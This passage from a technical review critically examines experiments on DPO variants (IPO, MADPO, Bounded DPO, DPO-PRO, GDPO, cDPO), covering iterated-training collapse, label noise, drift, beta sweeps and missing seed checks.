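In all of these experiments, the data and the reference model stay fixed. Developers often train in rounds instead, using responses from the latest model and sometimes making that model the new reference. Chen and colleagues study this repeated training mathematically, mainly for IPO, and find that a policy can become extreme even when no preference probability is near one.

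Their β is the inverse of the one used here. In the notation of the earlier sections, one round of IPO changes the margin between two responses to

h_new = αh_old + (g(y₁) − g(y₂))/β,

where h is relative to the original reference and g is a response's win rate against the sampled rivals. The number α says how far the reference follows the latest model. At α = 0 it stays fixed, and at α = 1 each round's model becomes the next round's reference.

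With two responses, the difference in win rates is always p* − ½, however often the model samples each one. The margin therefore settles at (p* − ½)/(β(1 − α)), as if β had been multiplied by 1 − α. The table gives the winner's final share for p* = 0.6 and an original reference that gives each response probability ½.

| α | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 88% |
| 0.9 | 73% | 99.995% |
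| 1 | 100% | 100% |

At α = 1, each round adds the same amount to the margin, so the margin grows without limit and the model collapses onto the top response. Chen and colleagues prove that this happens for any number of responses if the preferences are strictly strongly transitive. Strong transitivity means that if A ranks above B and B above C, then A beats C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. The largest preference in their illustrative matrix is only 0.88. They prove a similar result for DPO.

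Once there are three or more responses, IPO's margins depend on how the responses are sampled. Suppose raters prefer A to B 70% of the time, and a poor response C loses to A 99% of the time and to B 97.7% of the time. If 90% of the sampled rivals are C and the rest are split equally between A and B, both good responses win nearly all their comparisons, so IPO's margin between them is only 0.3 at β = 0.1. If the model stops producing C and samples A and B equally, the margin rises to 2. Chen and colleagues prove that sampling higher-ranked responses more often widens such gaps under suitable conditions. DPO's margin would be 8.5 in both cases, because these preferences follow Bradley–Terry.

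In their simulations, sampling more from the latest model left the final policy slightly less concentrated for both IPO and DPO, averaged over thousands of preference matrices. This doesn't support their further claim that such sampling makes collapse worse over many rounds, at least as a general rule. A smaller β had a much clearer effect, making the final policy more concentrated.

Cyclic preferences can prevent the policy from settling at all. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability ½ + a. If λ is the share of rivals sampled from the latest model, IPO's even policy becomes unstable when

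α² + a²λ²/(3β²) > 1.

With 60–40 preferences, α = 0.9 and all samples from the latest model, this happens at any β below about 0.13. For DPO, the second term is 16 times as large, so the threshold rises to about 0.53. Chen and colleagues also give conditions that guarantee convergence for any preferences. A developer can meet them by keeping the reference closer to the original model, raising β or mixing in more outside data.

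The simulations used four responses to each of 7,497 prompts from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people score responses on qualities such as correctness and verbosity. The preference probability for each pair of responses came from the difference in their scores on one randomly chosen quality. The resulting preference matrices included 4,924 that were strongly transitive and 118 that were cyclic. In runs of 3,000 rounds, raising α or lowering β generally made the policies more concentrated on the strongly transitive matrices and made them oscillate more on the cyclic ones, although α had little effect on the oscillations under DPO.

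The simulations used no language model. Each round moves directly to the exact optimum, so they leave out early stopping and shared weights, and 3,000 rounds is far more than a developer would run. The cycles also come partly from the method, since judging one pair on correctness and the next on verbosity can create a cycle that no rater expressed. Within those limits, the simulations separate two causes of a nearly deterministic policy that are easy to confuse in real training. The policy may have learned from near-certain labels, or it may have learned repeatedly from mild preferences while its reference was updated along with it.

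## Language-model experiments on the remedies

Language models trained with these remedies usually beat those trained with plain DPO, by a point or two on most benchmarks and by more than thirty points in one study of summaries. Little of this gain has been shown to come from better handling of near-certain labels. The one study that separated clear pairs from close ones got most of its gain from the close ones, and other studies changed β along with the loss or never tuned it.

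### Where MADPO's gain comes from

Rho compared MADPO, which uses a reward model to give close pairs more weight and clear pairs less, with plain DPO, IPO and β-DPO. β-DPO adjusts β for each batch and favours pairs of moderate difficulty. Rho used each method to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with LoRA on 97,712 pairs of Reddit summaries. Human raters had recorded their confidence in each choice, and the scores were spread fairly evenly from slight to strong preferences. For each method, Rho chose β from 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 using separate validation data.

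Gemini 3 Flash then compared summaries of 1,000 held-out posts. It judged each pair twice, with the order swapped, and a split verdict counted as a tie. The table gives MADPO's net win rate (wins minus losses) over five sampling temperatures from 0 to 1.

| Opponent | MADPO's net win rate |
|---|---|
| IPO | 64.8 to 68.0% |
| Plain DPO | 30.9 to 35.0% |
| β-DPO | 2.2 to 11.3% |

With 1,000 posts, the standard error of a net win rate can be as large as three points, so the smallest lead over β-DPO is weak evidence of a real difference. The lead over plain DPO is far too large to be sampling error.

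Rho also switched off each half of the method and compared the results with the model before preference training.

| Version | Net win rate over the starting model |
|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 42.0 to 44.9% |
| Damping clear pairs only | 48.3 to 52.4% |
| Amplifying close pairs only | 80.0 to 83.0% |

Damping, the part that deals with near-certain preferences, adds roughly seven points, while amplification adds nearly forty. When Rho compared the full method with the amplification-only version, the two were level at temperatures of 0.25 and above. At temperature 0, where the model always picks its most likely next token, the full method led by 5.2 points. Rho calls damping a necessary safeguard because of that lead, but the lead is one result out of five and is less than twice the largest possible standard error.

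The amplification works mainly by reducing the weight of labels that contradict the reward model, so the gain may come from training on labels that agree with the reward model more often. Running plain DPO after deleting the contradicted pairs would be an easy way to test this, but Rho didn't include that comparison.

Hyperparameters also had a large effect. With β fixed at 0.1 and greedy decoding, increasing the amplification limit c_max from 2 to 6 raised MADPO's net win rate over the starting model from 39.0% to 58.7%. The tuned amplification-only version scored over 80%, so tuning may have contributed as much as tripling c_max did. Rho doesn't report the tuned β for each method.

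### A stress test that plain DPO passed

The same study is the only one of the four examined here with a direct measurement of gradient norms. Rho turned off gradient clipping and reversed the labels of pairs with a large reward gap until reversed pairs made up 30% of the training data. He then trained with plain DPO, MADPO, and a version of MADPO without the cut-off on its weights.

Without the cut-off, MADPO's gradient norm rose by orders of magnitude in places, while MADPO with the cut-off and plain DPO both stayed stable. The cut-off gives the reversed pairs a weight of exactly 1, which makes their loss the plain DPO loss. The test therefore shows that MADPO needs the cut-off to avoid a problem that its own weights create, although Rho presents the result as evidence of MADPO's resilience.

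Nearly a third of the labels in the plain DPO run were confidently wrong, yet its gradients didn't explode, even without clipping. The ceiling of β on the gradient coefficient predicts this. Rho reports only gradient norms for this test, so it doesn't show whether the trained model was any good.

### Drift in a long run, small gains in short ones

Cho and colleagues studied a different kind of instability by measuring how far training moves the model and where it shifts probability. They trained the half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model for 100 epochs on 1% of UltraFeedback, about 640 pairs, at 50 to 100 times the learning rates in their main experiments. All methods used β = 0.1.

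Plain DPO lowered the probabilities of both chosen and rejected responses, so probability moved to text outside the dataset. Bounded DPO, which limits how much the model can gain by suppressing the rejected response, raised the chosen response's probability and lowered the rejected one's, as did DPO-Positive and DPO with an added log-likelihood term.

| Method | KL from the reference after 100 epochs |
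|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 372 |
| DPO with log-likelihood term | 347 |
| DPO-Positive | 240 |
| Bounded DPO | 177 |

For example, one prompt asked for X if X² + 3 = 12. The DPO model repeated a line of algebra over and over, the log-likelihood version produced a run of meaningless fractions, and DPO-Positive answered 0.8. Bounded DPO reached 3 or −3 through a muddled equation.

Bounding the loss roughly halved the drift, a real improvement on the problem this literature addresses. Cho and colleagues describe the bounded and DPO-Positive models as closely aligned with the reference, which is a generous description of KL values of 177 and 240. A larger β might have reduced plain DPO's drift by as much, but this experiment didn't vary β.

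Ordinary training produced much smaller differences. Cho and colleagues trained on all of UltraFeedback for up to three epochs, choosing the learning rate and number of epochs separately for each method. They scored the models on IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as a required length. Each score below is the mean of four accuracy measures.

| Method | 0.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
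|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 25.3 | 72.7 |
| DPO with log-likelihood term | 26.0 | 73.5 |
| DPO-Positive | 26.5 | 72.5 |
| Bounded DPO | 27.2 | 74.3 |

Bounded DPO scores highest at both model sizes, less than two points above plain DPO. On the strictest measure for the larger model, its lead is 2.6 points (14 of 541 prompts), and each score has a standard error of about two points. Each configuration ran once. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the small model scored 30.0% with bounded DPO, 29.0% with DPO-Positive and 27.5% with plain DPO.

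Bounded DPO also beat plain DPO on both benchmarks at every mixing weight λ that Cho and colleagues tried. This makes it less likely that the gain came from a lucky run of bounded DPO. But if all the comparisons use the same DPO run as the baseline, an unlucky run there would produce the same pattern.

The small-model table in their paper also includes SLiC, whose ranking loss gives a hard label a finite target. SLiC scored 25.7 on IFEval against DPO's 25.3, so in this setting a finite target alone barely improved the score.

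### Noise that removes certainty

DPO-PRO trains against the least favourable label probability within some distance δ of the recorded one. Kim and colleagues tested it on UltraFeedback with Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, at β = 0.25 throughout. A reward model supplied a soft label for each pair. To simulate noise, they replaced each label p with

(1 − α)p + α(1 − p),

where α is the noise level. They compared DPO-PRO with plain DPO and with DrDPO, an earlier robust method that guards against shifts in the whole dataset instead of only in the labels. In each cell of the table, the first number is the share of prompts on which a reward model scored the new response above the dataset's chosen one. The second is the equivalent win rate with GPT-4o-mini as judge.

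| Method | α = 0 | α = 0.3 | α = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 29.8 / 43.8 | 28.2 / 36.2 | 21.8 / 27.0 |
| DrDPO | 29.4 / 44.9 | 29.1 / 38.8 | 21.4 / 25.5 |
| DPO-PRO, δ = 0.008 | 32.6 / 43.2 | 27.8 / 35.2 | 22.0 / 28.8 |
| DPO-PRO, δ = 0.1 | 27.2 / 40.3 | 27.0 / 33.5 | 24.1 / 28.0 |

In Kim and colleagues' results, DPO and DrDPO both score higher than DPO-PRO on average reward and win rate at a noise level of α = 0.3, although the paper states that DPO-PRO wins on the reward-model measures at every noise level. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, plain DPO also beat DPO-PRO at α = 0 and α = 0.3. DPO-PRO's clear wins are at α = 0.6.

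A preference of 0.99 becomes 0.70 at α = 0.3 and 0.40 at α = 0.6, so at α = 0.6 the labels lean towards the worse response. A sensible method would learn nothing from them. With δ = 0.1, DPO-PRO does this in theory, because every label lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and its optimal margin for all of them is zero. DPO-PRO may therefore do well at α = 0.6 because it barely changes the model. A score for the model before preference training would settle this, but the table doesn't include one.

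The noisy runs also contain no near-certain labels, because the mixing formula keeps every label at or below 0.7. Only the α = 0 column is therefore relevant to saturation of p̂. In that column, DPO-PRO with the smallest δ gains 2.8 points when scored by the reward model and loses half a point when scored by GPT-4o-mini.

A second experiment, by Kim and colleagues, fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to write reward functions for a maternal health programme in India. Each function is a short formula that determines which mothers receive the limited number of phone calls from health workers. GPT-4o-mini judged the simulated consequences of each function.

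| Method | α = 0 | α = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 55.0% | 45.0% |
| DrDPO | 40.0% | 54.8% |
| DPO-PRO, δ = 0.1 | 35.3% | 63.9% |

Adding noise to the labels improved DPO-PRO by nearly 29 points. Robustness could explain a smaller drop than plain DPO's, but not an improvement. It's also odd that DPO-PRO trails plain DPO by 20 points on clean labels, because the two losses are identical for any pair on which all ten queries to the judge agreed. The evaluation may be noisy, since the whole dataset covers only 190 prompts. Alternatively, DPO-PRO may have overtrained on the clean labels and the noise may have limited this, though the same noise made plain DPO worse. Repeating the runs with new seeds would do more to explain these results than further theory.

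### GDPO and the case against cDPO

*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) reports the largest set of comparisons and inspired some of the later weighting schemes. It tested GDPO, which multiplies the margin by 2p̂ − 1, mainly on PaLM 2-XS, a small Google model. The larger PaLM 2-L supplied soft labels by scoring the two responses in each pair. Plain DPO used the same labels rounded to 0 or 1.

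PaLM 2-L's labels for the original pairs in two of the three public datasets were nearly all close to 0.5 or above 0.95. The third, Anthropic's harmlessness data, had a wider spread. To get more moderate preferences, the experimenters paired each dataset's preferred responses with new ones from PaLM 2-L. They did the same with Plasma Plan, a collection of everyday goals with step-by-step plans. The table gives the share of test prompts on which the trained model's answer beat PaLM 2-L's.

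| Training data | DPO | cDPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, new pairs | 16.9% | 17.2% | 19.3% |
| Anthropic Helpful, new pairs | 86.2% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| Anthropic Harmless, new pairs | 75.4% | 75.0% | 77.7% |
| Plasma Plan | 83.2% | 76.0% | 85.5% |
| Plasma Plan, strong preferences removed | 84.8% | 68.6% | 86.9% |
| Reddit summaries, original pairs | 22.9% | 23.1% | 24.4% |
| Anthropic Helpful, original pairs | 84.8% | 83.7% | 86.6% |
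| Anthropic Harmless, original pairs | 66.5% | 66.5% | 67.9% |

GDPO has the highest score in every row, beating DPO by 2.1 to 2.7 points in the first five and by 1.4 to 1.8 in the last three. The lead is smaller where near-certain labels are common, which fits the formula, since GDPO hardly changes a pair whose label is near one. GDPO also beat DPO by three to four points on Plasma Plan in a repeat of the test with two Gemma models.

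The fifth row also bears on near-certain preferences, because it uses a version of Plasma Plan from which the experimenters dropped the pairs with labels of 0.8 and above, leaving about half the data. Plain DPO scored 1.6 points higher without those pairs. With 861 test prompts and one run per setting, that gain could be chance, but a model that depended on strong preferences should have scored lower.

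PaLM 2-L both labelled the training pairs and judged the results, so the scores measure agreement with PaLM 2-L's preferences. On 861 pairs of plans, its judgements matched those of human judges 81.3% of the time. The paper reports that GDPO's improvements are statistically significant at p < 0.01, but each setting used one seed, so the test cannot account for variation between training runs.

cDPO's results are the surprise. It has a finite target for every soft label below one, which is the property that the theory recommends, and on Plasma Plan it finished 7 to 16 points behind plain DPO. Yet it was the best of the three at predicting which response PaLM 2-L would prefer. Plain DPO classified 94.0% of familiar pairs correctly, but only 61.6% of pairs that included a response from GPT-4 and 66.3% of those with one from GPT-3.5. cDPO had the best average over the three kinds of pair.

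The paper calls this an objective mismatch. cDPO fits the preference probabilities accurately, but a model that always picks its most likely token may still produce a mediocre response that is common in the data. The paper illustrates this with a bandit problem in which reward rises linearly across 100 actions and the 500,000 training samples cluster around actions 20 and 70. The experimenters fitted a reward to the preferences with each loss and derived the policy as π_data · e^(reward), normalised to sum to one. cDPO's policy peaked in the low-reward region, as the data did, while DPO and GDPO put probability on high-reward actions.

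This example illustrates the effect of β more than that of cDPO. The policy formula is the RLHF optimum at β = 1, so an accurate reward gives exactly the policy that maximises the objective. Suppose that a poor response is four times as common in the data as a good one, and that 75% of raters prefer the good one. At β = 1, the optimum multiplies the good response's odds by 3, so the poor response is still more likely, by four to three. At β = 0.5, it multiplies them by 9, and the good response becomes more likely, by nine to four. Lowering β therefore makes the preferred response more frequent. Hard labels have a similar effect because they inflate the fitted reward, but they provide no setting to control it.

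In the language-model comparison, the experimenters also didn't tune β separately for cDPO. On Plasma Plan, they tried β from 0.1 to 0.5 for DPO and GDPO, but gave cDPO the same β as DPO. At β = 0.1, cDPO's target margin for a label of 0.8 is 13.9, spread over a whole plan, and a smaller β would have let the model move further from its reference model. The results therefore show that cDPO underperforms at DPO's β when most labels are moderate, but not whether it would at its own best β. On the original Reddit and Harmless pairs, cDPO roughly matched DPO. When the experimenters trained one model on helpfulness and harmlessness data together, cDPO beat DPO on both by one to two points.

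Soft labels did not make GDPO noticeably more robust to labelling errors either. With 30% of the Plasma Plan labels flipped at random, DPO's score fell from 83.2% to 79.6% and GDPO's from 85.5% to 81.1%. GDPO scored higher throughout, but its score fell slightly more than DPO's.

### Less drift did not mean better text

The GDPO experiments also tracked log-probabilities during training. Plain DPO pushed both responses well below their reference probabilities and kept widening the gap. The log-probabilities moved least under cDPO, with GDPO in between. cDPO nevertheless wrote the worst plans of the three, which is evidence against this drift being the main reason DPO's output is worse.

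*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* argues that open-ended tasks require a model to lower the probabilities of both recorded answers, because better answers may exist. Mathematics and code, where few answers are correct, may be different. Cho and colleagues treat the same fall as a defect. The evidence is compatible with both positions, because Cho and colleagues' severe drift came from training for 100 epochs on a tiny dataset, while the GDPO experiments used a stopping rule that ended training much earlier.

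They saved a checkpoint every 200 steps for every method. If outputs on validation prompts began to run past the length limit, they kept only the last four checkpoints before that point, then used PaLM 2-L's ratings to pick the best one. This is sensible practice, but it means that the published scores compare models from before they broke down. The paper doesn't report how soon each method would have broken down, which is more relevant to evaluating a remedy for over-optimisation.

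### β sweeps

On Plasma Plan, plain DPO did best at β = 0.1 and GDPO at β = 0.3. DPO's true optimum could be lower, since 0.1 was the lowest value tested. The difference is expected from GDPO's multiplier, which makes a pair with a label of 0.8 train at β = 0.3 as though β were 0.18.

The same multiplier complicates the Reddit comparison. Both methods used β = 0.5, but GDPO's effective β was lower for every label below one, so the test was not fully controlled. The experimenters took DPO's β from earlier work and did not tune it on this dataset, so plain DPO at, say, β = 0.3 might have closed some of the 2.4-point gap.

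*GAW-PO* gives each rejected token its own weight. Standard DPO peaked near β = 0.02, whereas the weighted version continued to improve at lower values. This is the best sign in these sweeps that weighting can extend the range of usable β. But the weights reduce the penalty on every rejected token, and a uniform reduction might extend the range just as well.

These optima differ by a factor of five for plain DPO alone, and they come from different models, data and learning rates. A study that fixes β at 0.1 or 0.25, as Cho and colleagues and Kim and colleagues do, can easily run its baseline far from its best setting. The fixed value may also suit the new method poorly, but an author usually has more practice with that method.

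### How the remedies do as someone else's baseline

Most remedies are supported only by results from the researchers who proposed them. Papers that test a remedy as a baseline for another method give a fairer impression, although the researchers who write them have an incentive to show that the other method does better.

| Remedy | Test | Result relative to plain DPO |
|---|---|---|
| IPO | PaLM 2-XS, Reddit and Anthropic data, new pairs, β = 1 | 3.5 to 5 points better |
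| IPO | PaLM 2-XS, Reddit and Anthropic data, original pairs, β = 1 | 2.0 better on Reddit, 4.1 better on Helpful, 3.9 worse on Harmless |
| IPO | PaLM 2-XS, three Plasma Plan datasets, β = 0.1 | 24 to 37 points worse |
| IPO | Qwen2.5-7B, Reddit summaries, β from 0.01 to 0.1 | Much worse against MADPO |
| ROPO | PaLM 2-XS, six datasets | Within 1.3 points |
| DPO-Positive | Qwen2.5, IFEval | 1.2 better on the small model, 0.3 worse on the large |
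| DrDPO | Phi-3-mini, UltraFeedback, GPT-4o-mini as judge | 1.1 and 2.7 better at α = 0 and 0.3, 1.5 worse at 0.6 |

ROPO, which combines the DPO loss with a bounded term to resist wrong labels, showed almost no benefit. IPO's results look less contradictory when compared by β. It beat DPO in five of the six tests at β = 1, where its target margin is only 0.5, and did badly in all the tests at 0.1 or less. Rho concludes that IPO's uniform target is too rigid for summaries, but he tried no β above 0.1, and β = 1 had worked on summaries from the same source.

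IPO needed a larger β than DPO in these experiments, which is unexpected because its finite targets imply that it should need a smaller one to move the model as far. The squared loss produces larger gradients at smaller β, which may partly explain this, but the models, raters and training methods also differed. A single sweep of IPO from 0.01 to 1 on one dataset would resolve the question.

### Four checks on each study

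A study needs more than a final score to show that a remedy works by controlling near-certain labels. It would have to measure instability directly, report results on near-certain pairs separately, use a well-chosen β for plain DPO, and compare the remedy with simpler fixes such as early stopping, a lower learning rate or label smoothing.

| Method | Measured instability? | Separated near-certain pairs? | Tuned DPO's β? | Tried cheaper fixes? |
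|---|---|---|---|---|
| MADPO | Gradient norms, in one stress test | Yes, by reward gap | Yes, three values | No |
| Bounded DPO | Likelihood drift and KL, in one 100-epoch run | No | No, fixed at 0.1 | Partly: chose learning rate and epochs for each method |
| DPO-PRO | No | No, and the noisy runs had none | No, fixed at 0.25 | No |
| GDPO | Likelihood drift and reward gap | Partly: one set of runs removed strong preferences | On Plasma Plan only | Partly: stopped every method early |

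None of the four papers reports how much results vary across random seeds, which would be the most direct evidence of unstable training and requires only repeated runs. None tests label smoothing with a uniform constant on hard labels either, although it takes one line of code. The closest test is cDPO in the GDPO experiments, but there each pair had its own soft label from PaLM 2-L, and β was not tuned for cDPO.
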